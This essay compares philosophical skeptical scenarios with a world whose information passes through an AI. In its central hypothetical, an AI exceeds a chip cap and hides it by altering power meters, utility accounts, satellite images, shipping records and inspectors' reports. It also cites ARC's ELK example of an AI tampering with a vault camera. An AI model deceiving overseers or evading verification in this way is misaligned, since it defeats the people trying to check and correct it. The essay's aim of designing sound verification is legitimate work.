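# Skeptical scenarios as models of a world whose information passes through an AI

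## The skeptical argument and its three best-known scenarios

Skepticism about the external world is the view that nobody knows, or has good reason to believe, anything about what lies outside their own mind, such as that the earth is old or that they have hands. Few people hold this view, and only about 5% of philosophers did in a survey that Leitz (2022) cites in *The Genealogy of Demonology*. Philosophers study it because short arguments with plausible premises lead to it, and it is hard to say which premise is false. Many of these arguments start from a story in which someone has all the experiences of an ordinary life, but the world is quite different from how it seems. The experiences might come from a demon, a computer connected to a brain in a tank, or a simulation that some later civilization runs.

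Advanced AI could lead to a situation partly like the ones in these stories. An AI might be able to alter most of the instruments, records and messages through which people learn about the world, including about the AI itself. Suppose an AI has agreed to use at most 100,000 chips, and people want to check that it stays within that limit. If the meter readings, satellite images and inspectors' reports all pass through systems the AI can alter, the people checking seem to be in something like the position of the demon's victim. How close the likeness is depends on exactly what the skeptical arguments claim and on the details of each story.

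### Two arguments for skepticism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* defines a skeptical hypothesis as one that, if true, would mean that a person does not know some ordinary thing she thinks she knows, and could not tell her situation apart from one in which she does know it. Her belief could still be true. In the encyclopedia's example, a demon gives a bodiless mind the experience of having hands while dangling a pair of unattached hands in front of it. The victim correctly believes that there are hands in front of her, but she does not know it. Because such cases complicate the arguments, the usual versions use hypotheses on which the ordinary belief is plainly false, such as the hypothesis that I am a handless brain in a vat.

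The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, states what philosophers call the closure argument roughly as follows:

1. I cannot know that the evil-demon hypothesis is false.
2. If I cannot know that the evil-demon hypothesis is false, I cannot know that I have hands.
3. So I cannot know that I have hands.

Hands are only the traditional example. Any other claim about the external world would do in their place.

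The argument is named after the closure principle, which supports its "if" premise. In *Reconsidering Closure, Underdetermination, and Infallibilism*, Briesen (2010) states the principle as follows: if someone knows p, and knows that p entails q, then she knows q. Knowledge is "closed" under known entailment much as the whole numbers are closed under addition, where adding two whole numbers always gives another whole number. People rely on the principle all the time. In Leitz's example, I know that Stan cannot be both at the party and in India, so when I learn that he is at the party, I know that he is not in India. Having hands likewise excludes being a handless brain, so if I know that I have hands, I should be able to know that I am not such a brain.

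Briesen gives one argument that I cannot know whether I am a brain in a vat. The question is about my position in the world, and pure thought does not answer such questions. I would have to look, or have someone X-ray my skull. But I can trust the result only as far as I have independent reason to think that I really carried out the test rather than hallucinated it, and whether I am hallucinating is what I wanted to find out. In the same way, nobody learns whether a meter works by reading that meter. Briesen does not endorse this reasoning, but he thinks it appealing enough to need an answer, and he notes that the main replies to skepticism each reject some step of it.

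The underdetermination argument concerns evidence. With hands and vats filled in, Briesen's version runs:

1. If my evidence does not favor the belief that I have hands over the hypothesis that I am a brain in a vat, my evidence does not justify me in believing that I have hands.
2. My evidence does not favor that belief over the vat hypothesis.
3. So I have no justification for believing that I have hands.
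4. So I do not know that I have hands.

In this argument, evidence "favors" one hypothesis over another if it makes that hypothesis more reasonable to believe. The principle behind the opening premise is hard to fault in everyday cases. If a bootprint fits two brothers, it is evidence that one of them was there, but it would be odd to conclude from it that the older one was. The later steps also assume that all justification comes from evidence and that knowledge requires justification. Briesen grants both assumptions for the sake of discussion and acknowledges that they are very controversial.

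Leitz gives the claim about evidence a probabilistic form. Take any piece of evidence e, and divide the probability of observing e if I am a brain in a vat by the probability of observing it if I am not:

P(e | vat) / P(e | not vat) = 1

This quotient, called a likelihood ratio, equals 1 because whoever invented the scenario made the experiences match. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the new odds on a hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Someone who gave the vat hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance before opening her eyes should give it the same chance afterwards.

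This result does not make the vat as probable as the ordinary world. To reach that conclusion, the skeptic must also claim that nothing apart from evidence could have made the ordinary world the more reasonable hypothesis to begin with. This claim comes close to the assumption about justification that Briesen marks as controversial. Much of the dispute over skepticism is about what the starting odds should be, which the likelihood ratio does not determine.

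The philosopher Anthony Brueckner argued, roughly, that the skeptic is asking for certainty. In his view, the closure argument gets its support from the underdetermination argument, and both assume that evidence justifies a belief only if it guarantees that the belief is true. Hardly any philosopher accepts that assumption, since it would make every prediction from past experience unreasonable, so if Brueckner were right, most philosophers could ignore the whole problem. Briesen answers that the point about hallucinated tests supports the claim that I cannot know the scenario to be false, and that this support doesn't depend on demanding a guarantee. This seems correct, and it matters for the comparison with AI because an inspector who asks only for good evidence can still find that her only test of an instrument relies on that instrument.

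### Global and local hypotheses

Chalmers calls the demon hypothesis a global skeptical hypothesis because, if true, it would threaten nearly all our beliefs about the external world. A local skeptical hypothesis would threaten only some of them. His example is that the zebra in front of you is a mule painted with stripes.

The mule scenario comes from Dretske's *Epistemic Operators* (1970). You take your son to the zoo, see striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras", and tell him that they are zebras. If they are, they are not mules that the zoo authorities have cleverly disguised. But do you know that they are not? A well-disguised mule would also have stripes, and zoo authorities who disguised a mule would be unlikely to label it as one, so neither the stripes nor the sign helps you answer. Dretske says your evidence for zebras "has been effectively neutralized" when the question is about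 disguised mules.

Both skeptical arguments can start from the mule as easily as from the demon, but the mule leaves the doubter more beliefs to rely on. A parent who seriously suspects the zoo of painting a mule can rub the animal with a wet sponge or ask a vet for a blood test. These checks rely on beliefs that the painted-mule hypothesis doesn't challenge, such as that water affects paint and that the vet is qualified. No such check works against the demon, because the sponge's existence is also in doubt. Leitz, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Penelope Maddy, calls this the "from-scratch" challenge: to rule out the demon, one would have to justify one's beliefs without using anything else one thinks one knows.

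Chalmers points out, though, that local hypotheses would be enough to threaten all of our empirical knowledge if each empirical belief faced a different one. They would still not supply any one possibility in which we are entirely out of touch with the world.

In the example of the 100,000 chips, the suspicion that somebody has tampered with the power meter at one data center is local. An inspector can compare the meter with the utility's bills. The suspicion that an AI can alter every channel bearing on the number of chips (a channel is any path by which evidence reaches people) is much wider, because it also puts the bills in doubt. It still gives the inspector no reason to doubt most of what she believes about her hands, her kitchen and the zoo.

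### Descartes's demon

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), the French philosopher René Descartes, who was not a skeptic, uses doubt as a tool for finding beliefs that nothing can shake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* (1997) quotes his comparison of this method to that of an architect who digs out sandy topsoil to build on rock. He therefore sets an extremely high standard, withholding assent from anything he can find a reason to doubt, even a far-fetched one.

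In the First Meditation, Descartes raises doubts in stages. His senses sometimes mislead him about things that are very small or far away, but that gives him no reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in his dressing gown, holding a piece of paper. Dreams give him a better reason, because he has often dreamt that he was sitting there when he was undressed and in bed, and he finds no sure sign that distinguishes waking from sleep. But dreaming gives him no reason to doubt arithmetic and geometry, since two and three make five and a square has four sides whether he is awake or asleep.

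Descartes then asks how he knows that an all-powerful God has not made him perceive an earth, a sky and extended things just as he does now, when none of them exist. Such a God might also make him go wrong each time he adds two and three. Descartes doubts that God's goodness rules this out, because the same goodness ought to rule out occasional deception too, and God evidently permits some. Atheism does not help either, because the less powerful the cause of Descartes's existence, the more likely it is that he is so imperfect as to be always wrong.

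Descartes introduces the demon only after this, as a stand-in for God, whom he holds to be supremely good. He supposes that "some malignant demon, who is at once exceedingly potent and deceitful" has put all his skill into deceiving him. Under this supposition, the sky, the air, the earth, colors, shapes and sounds are illusions, and Descartes regards himself as having no hands, eyes, flesh or blood.

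On a close reading, the demon fakes the senses, and the doubt about adding two and three belongs to the deceiving God a few paragraphs earlier. Later writers usually merge the two figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, credits the demon with the power to deceive anyone about almost any proposition. Merging them does no harm when the question is whether someone has hands, but the two powers are different. A victim whose senses are faked can still reason properly about the false data. Spoiling the victim's addition interferes with the mind itself, and it is then unclear what the victim could do even with good data. Chalmers sets interference with the mind aside and considers only scenarios that change the surroundings and keep the experiences the same, which is all that either skeptical argument about hands needs.

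Descartes also explains that no danger can come of doubting so much, because for the time being he is seeking knowledge and not action. That reasoning does not cover people who have to decide whether an AI has broken an agreement, because they have to act on their conclusions.

Leitz traces the demon scenario to medieval theology, and in particular to a condemnation issued at Paris in 1277. After it, a philosopher risked serious trouble by denying that God can produce by himself every effect that a created thing can cause. Since a tree can cause someone to have the experience of seeing it, God could cause the same experience without the tree. Fourteenth-century writers used this reasoning to develop scenarios of total deception, but for purposes that had little to do with skepticism. On Leitz's account, skeptics took up the idea only after Descartes.

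### Putnam's vat

The brain in a vat replaces the spirit with a laboratory. Real neuroscience gives the scenario some of its plausibility. Leitz mentions a patient who reported seeing a train station in his neighborhood when researchers electrically stimulated part of his visual system, though producing one such experience is far from producing a lifetime of them.

The version philosophers discuss most comes from Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Wright (1992) recounts in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat* that Putnam begins with an evil scientist who removes people's brains and puts them in a vat of nutrients. A computer connected to the nerve endings supplies each brain with the experiences of a normal life.

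Putnam then changes the story so that all human beings, perhaps all sentient beings, are brains in the vat, and there is no scientist. By sheer chance, all that exists is a vat of brains and the automatic machinery that looks after it. Putnam calls this absurd but asks the reader to suppose it anyway. The machinery gives the brains one collective hallucination rather than many unrelated ones, so when one brain has the experience of speaking, another has the experience of hearing what it said. The other minds the inhabitants talk to therefore really exist, and if the inhabitants are wrong about anything, it is about bodies, rooms and trees.

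The confinement is also lifelong. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Putnam specifies a world in which every sentient being "is and always was" a brain in a vat. Nobody there has ever seen a tree, or learned the word "tree" from someone who had. Putnam needed this detail for his argument, based on a theory of what words refer to, that we are not in such a vat. Someone whose brain was put in a vat only recently is in a different position, because she learned her words among real trees. Philosophers call her case recent envatment. Briesen recommends it to readers who find Putnam's argument convincing, though it limits the skeptical conclusion to what we know about our present surroundings.

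With the scientist gone, nobody in the story is trying to deceive the brains, and the machinery would not react if one of them grew suspicious and began to run tests. The closure and underdetermination arguments work just as well without a deceiver, because they require only that the experiences match. The absence of a deceiver matters more for the comparison with AI. An AI that had exceeded its cap could have a reason to hide the fact, and it could adjust what it showed to whatever the inspectors tried next, as Descartes's demon could but Putnam's machinery could not.

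### Bostrom's simulation argument

Descartes and Putnam give no reason to think their scenarios are true, but Nick Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) gives a conditional reason to think that we are living in a simulation.

Bostrom's argument starts from the possibility of a "posthuman" civilization, one that has developed most of the technology, including the computing power, that physical law permits. Such a civilization could run ancestor-simulations, which simulate the whole mental history of a people like its own forebears in enough detail that the simulated people are conscious and notice nothing wrong. He assumes that a computer running the right processes would be conscious even without biological neurons. A simulated person exists only as part of the computation and has no brain in a tank.

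Bostrom concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our stage go on to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations have an interest in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in a simulation.

The reasoning behind this is a head count:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Here f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations. f_P is the fraction of civilizations at our stage that become posthuman, and f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations with the interest and means to run ancestor-simulations. N is the average number of ancestor-simulations that each interested civilization runs. The 1 in the denominator is a civilization's own unsimulated history. The formula counts histories and assumes that original and simulated ones contain the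 same number of people on average.

If f_P = 0.01, f_I = 0.1 and N = 10,000, then out of 1,000 civilizations, ten become posthuman, and one of those ten is interested in running simulations and runs 10,000 of them. That gives 10,000 simulated histories and 1,000 original ones, so the simulated share is 10,000 / 11,000, or about 0.91. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10 and 10 / 11 ≈ 0.91. About ten people in eleven are simulated in this example, even though 99% of civilizations never become posthuman and 90% of those that do run no simulations.

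For f_sim to be low, at least one factor in the product has to be tiny. If only one posthuman civilization in 10,000 were interested, f_I would be 0.0001, the product would be 0.01, and f_sim would fall to about 0.01. But N could be vastly larger than 10,000. Bostrom estimates that a single computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. If N is that large, f_sim stays close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is very nearly zero, and those are the other two alternatives on the list.

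According to Bostrom's principle, if I know that a fraction x of the people with experiences like mine are simulated, and I have no information that bears on which group I belong to, my degree of belief that I am simulated should be x. In the worked example, the head count sets the starting odds at ten to one in favor of a simulation. Nothing I see or hear afterwards changes those odds, because both groups see and hear the same kinds of things, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.

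Bostrom's paper concludes only that one of the three alternatives holds, so Leitz overstates it in writing that Bostrom argues, on plausible assumptions, that the simulation scenario is probably true. Someone who is confident that civilizations like ours destroy themselves can accept the argument and still think it very unlikely that she is simulated. In a newspaper version, *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom (2003) writes of "a significant probability" that the reader lives in a computer simulation and says that he means it literally. A reader who divided her confidence equally among the three alternatives would put about a third of it on living in a simulation. Bostrom also calls the scenario of the film *The Matrix*, in which intelligent machines keep human brains in tanks to produce power, ridiculous.

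Evidence could change whatever probability she assigns to living in a simulation. Evidence that civilizations tend to survive would raise it, for example, and so would signs that our descendants will want to run such simulations. No comparable evidence bears on Descartes's demon or Putnam's brain in a vat. Descartes needed only a ground for doubt, however thin, and Putnam wanted a case on which to test a theory of meaning, so neither needed a probability. The closure argument doesn't need one either, since it works with any possibility that I cannot know to be false. To get a probability, Bostrom relies on empirical premises about computers and civilizations, which are just the sort of belief that a global skeptic says nobody is entitled to.

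## What it means for an AI to control sensing and communication

A demon or a simulator supplies all of a person's evidence at once, whereas an AI would more likely gain control of evidence one system at a time, as people handed over their power grids, archives and telephone networks to it. The more of these systems it controlled, the more closely its victims would resemble the demon's.

An AI-mediated information environment is one in which an AI can alter most of the instruments, records and messages through which people learn about the world. A description of a particular case must specify which channels exist, which ones the AI can alter, and whether people can tell.

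### Channels and the power to alter them

Almost anything can be a channel. Information about the number of chips in a data center can come through the electricity meter, delivery notes, a satellite photograph, or an employee who complains at dinner about the noise of the fans.

Altering a channel means changing what it would otherwise have delivered. An AI could do this by inventing, changing, deleting or withholding a record. The definition concerns what the AI can do, so an AI that could rewrite every electricity meter reading in the country but never does still creates an AI-mediated information environment. People there would have true beliefs about their electricity, but they would be relying on the AI not to alter the readings.

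An AI can run a network without being able to alter what passes over it. A postal service, for example, can lose a sealed letter but cannot rewrite it without breaking the seal. A digital signature similarly protects electronic messages, because the recipient can detect any later change by checking the signature. This protection fails if the AI gets the sender's secret key or tampers with the instrument before it signs anything. An outside channel is one that the AI under examination cannot alter.

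People may know which channels the AI can alter, know only that it can alter some, or suspect nothing. Suppose it can alter four of the five meters at a site, and nobody knows which one it can't. If the AI is hiding something, the fifth meter's reading will differ from the other four. An inspector can then see that something is wrong, but a broken meter would produce the same pattern. A channel the AI can't alter is much more useful when people know which one it is.

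People already get some of their evidence through AI systems. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of published US news articles. They expect future systems to run experiments, gather news, and reorganize archives in ways that affect which records people can still find and read. They are mainly concerned with how this would affect human knowledge and skills. Writing some of the news does not let a system change what other reporters write, so the current situation is still far from a world whose information passes through an AI.

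### Degrees of control

At the lowest degree, the AI controls only its own statements. If it reports that it is using 90,000 chips, for example, people can decide whether to believe it, as they would with any witness. They have a lot of practice making such judgments.

An AI that controls instruments can make their readings agree with its statements. In a well-known example from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by the research group ARC (summarized in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*), an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show, and another looks for plans after which the camera will still show a diamond. Keeping thieves out would work, but so would placing a screen with a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. People who watch only the video would then be deceived, even though nobody asked the AI to deceive anyone.

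A demon presumably knows that the sky it displays is false, but ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* raises the worry that a predictor of this kind might not distinguish a good outcome from tampered sensors at all. Asking the AI would then be useless even if the AI were honest, though the owner of the diamond could still walk into the vault and look.

An AI that controls archives can also falsify records of the past. If an AI starts falsifying a meter in June, the June readings may not fit those from May, and anyone who kept the May readings can notice. If the AI can also rewrite the archive, it can change the May readings to match. People would still have paper copies and their own memories.

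The next degree is control of all remote communication, including telephone, video, mail and broadcasting. A colleague in another city may then be an imitation. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a similar case, a simulation that contains a single city with real inhabitants, a false screen at the city's edge, and fake news from everywhere else. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that this would be much harder than it sounds. If a New Yorker remembers a long video call with a friend in California, something had to produce the friend's half of the conversation, and she could easily have spotted a crude model. The friend will also mention other people, who will sometimes appear on video, so the simulators soon need detailed models of an enormous number of people. Chalmers adds that advanced language models might do the job, but would themselves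 be high-grade simulations.

In Schwitzgebel's story, anyone who leaves the city stops existing and returns with false memories of a trip. An AI that controlled only remote communication could not do that, so the New Yorker could take a train to California and ask her friend whether they had really spoken.

At the furthest degree, the AI controls perception itself, through brain implants or permanent virtual reality. Someone who goes to look at the meter then sees only what the AI supplies. This is close to recent envatment, since the victims lived normally beforehand. It still doesn't give the AI control over how they think. Chalmers calls that further power mind control, and it could arise with or without a simulation.

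### The limit of 100,000 chips

In the compute-cap example, the AI may use no more than 100,000 chips at once. These are the specialized processors that train and run large AI models, usually counted in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. People check the limit with power-meter readings, satellite images, shipping records and inspectors' reports, and the AI runs the networks that carry all four. Verification means obtaining evidence that would probably have looked different if the AI had broken the agreement.

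Real proposals for international AI agreements use the same channels, although the suspected party is usually a state or a company. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" to explain why limits on chips are popular.

When instruments report accurately, each channel supplies useful evidence. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, so one with 100,000 should draw about 100. Satellites can usually spot a facility with 10,000 or more chips by its cooling equipment, because 10,000 chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers next to a building that small is very unusual. A 100-chip facility fits inside a 12-meter shipping container with no noticeable cooling outside, so satellites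 can't identify it.

Shipping records cover the chips on their way to the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a chain of custody in which firms document each transfer and period of storage, and inspectors audit the factories' inventories. Such records are far from complete today. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organization Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for.

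*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would let inspectors enter buildings that house AI chips. It would combine these inspections with tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Measurements from outside a building would give only some clues about what the chips were doing. If the available methods could not provide enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or some other approved method would have to confirm that they stayed off.

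Now suppose the AI is really using 150,000 chips. The extra 50,000 draw about 50 megawatts day and night, and some power station has to supply it. To hide this, the AI must lower the readings at the site and adjust the utility's accounts to match. It must remove the extra cooling towers from the satellite images and the extra chips from the shipping records and factory inventories. If an inspector counts the racks, the AI must change her report on its way to headquarters and keep her from discovering the change when she next talks to her superiors.

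Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that instruments would always detect an excess of this size, even when they work properly. They consider it difficult to hide a facility with 100,000 chips, but they cannot rule out hidden facilities with between 10,000 and 100,000 if somebody is actively concealing them. An AI that edits the satellite images could keep a facility hidden without concealing the building itself.

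*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors that measure such things as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. A complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but the layers that depend on hardware need much more research before they would be hard to evade.

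How independent the layers are depends on who is cheating. A government that bribes a technician to rig a power sensor still hasn't silenced the whistleblowers, but an AI that runs the networks might use the same access to reach the sensor data, the whistleblowers' hotline and the recordings of interviews. Baker and colleagues also say that how well whistleblower programs work depends on how many accomplices the cheater needs and how loyal they are. An AI that ran a largely automated data center might need very few. Interviews and tips would be more reliable if people handled them face to face and carried the results home themselves.

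### How the example compares with the three scenarios

The table puts the compute-cap example next to the demon, the vat and the simulation. Its last column assumes the AI controls instruments, archives and remote communication, but not perception.

| | Descartes's demon | Putnam's vat | Bostrom's simulation | The AI in the compute-cap example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is faked? | Everything the senses present, including one's own body | Bodies, rooms and trees, if anything | Perhaps nothing, since philosophers dispute whether a simulated world is a fake one | Readings, records and messages about chips, and whatever else the AI needs to change to protect that story |
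| Since when? | Descartes gives no starting date | Always | Since the simulation began | Since the AI gained control of the channels, after people had learned about the world in the ordinary way |
| By whom, and why? | A powerful deceiver bent on deceiving | Nobody, since the machinery exists by chance | A later civilization with an interest in simulating people like its forebears | An AI that has broken an agreement and wants to hide it |
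| Are other people real? | The victim cannot tell | Yes, as other brains in the vat | Yes, as other simulated people | Yes, though a voice on the telephone may be an imitation |
| Is the victim's reasoning altered? | Not by the demon, though the deceiving God might spoil even simple sums | No | No | No |
| Could any test reveal it? | No | No observation could, though Putnam offers an argument from the meanings of words | Ordinary observation could not, though evidence about civilizations changes the probability | Yes, if people can reach an outside channel, for instance by going to count the chips |

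In a demon scenario, as Leitz uses the term, some broad or important class of ordinary beliefs is false and no evidence can reveal it. The compute-cap example has neither feature. A false belief about the number of chips may be very important, but it is only one belief, and visiting the building would provide evidence against it.

The AI also exists in the physical world, so its activities have effects it does not choose. Its chips heat the air and need cooling, and trucks have to deliver them. The AI can control what people hear about the heat, but it cannot stop the chips from producing it. The demon does not have this problem, because in its victim's case there is no real building for anyone to visit.

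To deceive people, the AI therefore has to monitor the channels, compute convincing substitutes and keep them consistent with each other. Each substitute also gives people something else they might compare with their own observations. The resources needed grow with the number of people who might check and the number of ways they could do it. Descartes doesn't have to consider whether his demon has enough resources to deceive him.

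The AI has much less to fabricate, however, if it deceives people only where it has a reason to. Chalmers's point about the video call applies to a simulator who has to invent everything outside the city. In the AI's world, California and the friend both exist, so the AI can pass on nearly all of what she says and change one sentence about a delivery of chips. This kind of deception takes far less work than Schwitzgebel's, and it may be harder to notice, since everything else the friend says will prove true when checked.

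People can also still go and look at things, remember what they saw, and talk in person. They can walk to a power station, recall how loud the cooling fans were last year, and compare their observations. Each of these abilities has limits. Nobody can see from the road whether a building holds 100,000 chips or 150,000, and memory is a poor record of how much power it used. Talking in person may help most, because two people who meet can check whether each received the message the other sent. A demon's victim can't do that with any confidence, because the other person may be part of the deception.

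### Relying on others, and relying on the party under examination

Depending on others for evidence is not in itself a reason for worry. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of these, but he doesn't have time to look into them all. He argues that B can have good reasons to believe a claim if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons are evidence that A has done the work needed to find out whether the claim is true, not evidence for the claim itself.

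Scientists rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and about 50 more collecting data, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the community knows them. A person who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. So it is reasonable for an inspector to trust a meter she could not build and images from a satellite she could not launch.

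Hardwig allows that a layperson can rationally refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the outcome, or who is lying or covering for colleagues. He thinks these suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the arguments and will catch a colleague who argues in bad faith. A layperson who distrusts one expert can usually only ask another. Hardwig points out that this extends her dependence on experts, but it is still sensible.

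The AI in the compute-cap example has an obvious stake in the answer, and asking another expert may not help. If the inspector sends the meter data to an independent power engineer, her question, the data, the engineer's reply and the evidence of his competence all pass through networks that the AI can alter. Hardwig says that a sound chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence. There may well be such a person, perhaps a technician who has counted the racks, but the chain can still fail because the AI can alter the count before it reaches the inspector.

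Authorities often start with what the people they are examining tell them. Taxpayers declare their own incomes, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under supervision because their owners declare them. These arrangements work because the authorities can check the declarations against another source. A tax office can ask the employer and the bank, whose answers reach it without going through the taxpayer. In the compute-cap example, there is no such independent source.

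Control over sensing also changes what kind of evidence a meter reading is. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), which discusses how AI models should judge what users tell them, distinguishes what one can check by inspection, such as whether an argument is valid, from claims one has to take on somebody's word. An argument's validity doesn't depend on its source, but a source's motive to deceive does affect how plausible its claims are. People normally treat a meter reading as something they have inspected. If the AI can rewrite the reading, the inspector is in effect taking the AI's word for it, and she should give it about as much weight as the AI's own statement about the chips.

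More capable AI would not solve this. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) draws on philosophical accounts in which a trustworthy source must be both competent and responsive to the people who depend on it. An AI could know exactly how many chips it was using and judge very well what its inspectors would believe, but both abilities would help it mislead them if it wanted to.

### Whether the comparison exaggerates

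Some of the differences in the table are so large that the comparison may do more harm than good. The demon can fake anything by stipulation. Someone who compares an AI to the demon may assume the AI has the same power without asking how it would get it.

Leitz describes a similar slide in arguments about dreams. A dreamer can often find signs that she is dreaming, for instance by trying to read a clock, so ordinary dreams are not demon scenarios. A skeptical argument requires a dream without any such signs, and Leitz remarks that ordinary dreams give us no reason to think such dreams happen or are even possible. Likewise, an AI's ability to forge a meter reading is no evidence that it could forge a whole town's conversations, let alone everything everyone sees.

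The comparison could also discourage people from trying to verify what an AI does. If no observation could ever count against the deceiver, adding meters or inspectors would be pointless. People might then give up on agreements with AI, or make them without checking compliance. Both would be mistakes if visiting the data center could settle the matter.

The comparison with skeptical scenarios can also make tampering by an AI seem less serious than it is. Few people worry about Descartes's demon, so a reader who puts such tampering in the same category may dismiss it as a puzzle for philosophers. But forging a meter reading is an ordinary kind of fraud, which people can take seriously without a theory of knowledge.

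The skeptical scenarios are best understood as a limiting case, which an AI's control over information approaches as outside channels disappear. People who design safeguards often work from such cases without predicting that they will occur. ARC does this in its research on getting AI models to report what they know. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC says that for every training method it had thought of, it could describe a case in which the model would give plainly bad answers despite knowing better. It also says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

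This reply seems right, but it defends a fairly modest use of the comparison. The limiting case shows what people would lose if the last outside channel closed, but not how close any actual AI is to that point. It can also help people choose between checks. If inspectors count the racks themselves, write the total on paper and carry it home, the check works even against an AI that controls every instrument, archive and telephone line. The check would fail against an AI that controlled what the inspectors saw, but that is a poor reason not to send them.

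## Semantic externalism and what our words refer to

The skeptical arguments assume that someone whose experiences come from a demon or a computer has the same beliefs as someone living an ordinary life. On this assumption, a brain in a vat wrongly believes that it has hands. But its belief is about hands only if its word "hands" refers to hands. If the word refers to something else in the brain's surroundings, the brain isn't thinking about hands, so it can't be wrong about them.

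Semantic externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends on the speaker's surroundings and history as well as on what is in the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam used it to argue that we have not always been brains in a vat. If a similar argument worked for people whose information passes through an AI, then an AI that replaced everything they saw might also change what their words referred to, and their beliefs might still be true.

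### Twin Earth

Putnam's *Brains in a vat* starts with an ant that crawls across a patch of sand and happens to leave a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would say the ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him and did not intend to depict him. Looking like Churchill is not enough to make the line a picture of him. Putnam thinks the same holds for words and mental images, which need some further connection to the things they stand for.

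His Twin Earth story suggests what that connection might be. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a molecular structure very different from H2O, which Putnam calls XYZ. The liquid still looks and tastes like water. Oscar, who lives on Earth and knows no chemistry, points at a glass and says "That is water." On Twin Earth his double, who matches him in every internal respect, does the same. According to Putnam, Oscar's statement is true only if his glass contains H2O, and his double's is true only if the glass contains XYZ. If someone flew a glass of XYZ to Earth and gave it to Oscar, he would call it water and be mistaken. The two men are alike on the inside, so the difference between their statements must come from outside them. (Real human bodies consist mostly of water, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*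 (2013) treats this as an accident of the example.)

Putnam thinks the two words already differed in 1750, before chemists on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Oscar doesn't need to know any chemistry, as long as he would accept correction from a chemist.

The philosopher Tyler Burge extended the idea to social conventions. Suppose the people around Oscar's double also count broad, overstuffed armchairs as sofas. When the double says that sofas are delightful, he is talking partly about those armchairs, even if he has never considered how sofas differ from armchairs. A real example is that British and American English swap the words "chicory" and "endive", so a Briton and an American who can't tell the two greens apart may have the same thing in mind when they order "endive" but be referring to different plants.

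Some philosophers reject these examples. Others accept them but think that Oscar and his double also share a "narrow" content that does not depend on their surroundings, perhaps something like "the drinkable liquid around here". If the second group is right, an argument from externalism applies to only part of the content of a person's thoughts.

### Putnam's argument about the vat

Putnam's argument relies on the principle that a speaker cannot refer to trees if she has had no causal contact with trees, or with things she could use to describe them. Someone who has never seen a volcano can still refer to volcanoes, because she has dealt with mountains and fire and has talked to people who know about volcanoes. Putnam's lifelong vat-dwellers have had no such contact with trees, and neither has anyone they talk to. Wright points out that this principle is weaker than a full causal theory of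 reference. It requires some suitable causal link for words like "elephant", but it does not imply that causal links explain everything about reference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* gives a short version of the argument that Anthony Brueckner and several others have adopted. With "vat" as the sample word, it runs:

1. If I have always been a brain in a vat, my word "vat" does not refer to vats.
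2. My word "vat" refers to vats.
3. So I have not always been a brain in a vat.

A brain in a vat has plenty of contact with the vat it floats in, but this doesn't undermine the opening premise, because the vat has no special link with the brain's word "vat". The vat keeps the brain alive and so contributes equally to its use of every word, including "tree" and "Tuesday". Some part of the computer's program presumably prompts the brain to use "vat", so the word refers either to that part of the program or to nothing.

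In *The Externalist and the Structuralist Responses To Skepticism*, Chalmers finds a "smallish hole" here. The brain and its vat might be part of a larger computer simulation. The brain in the vat and the brains it seems to see would then all consist of computation, and might belong to the same kind. In that case, the brain's words could refer to the right sort of thing, and its sentence "I am a brain in a vat" would be true.

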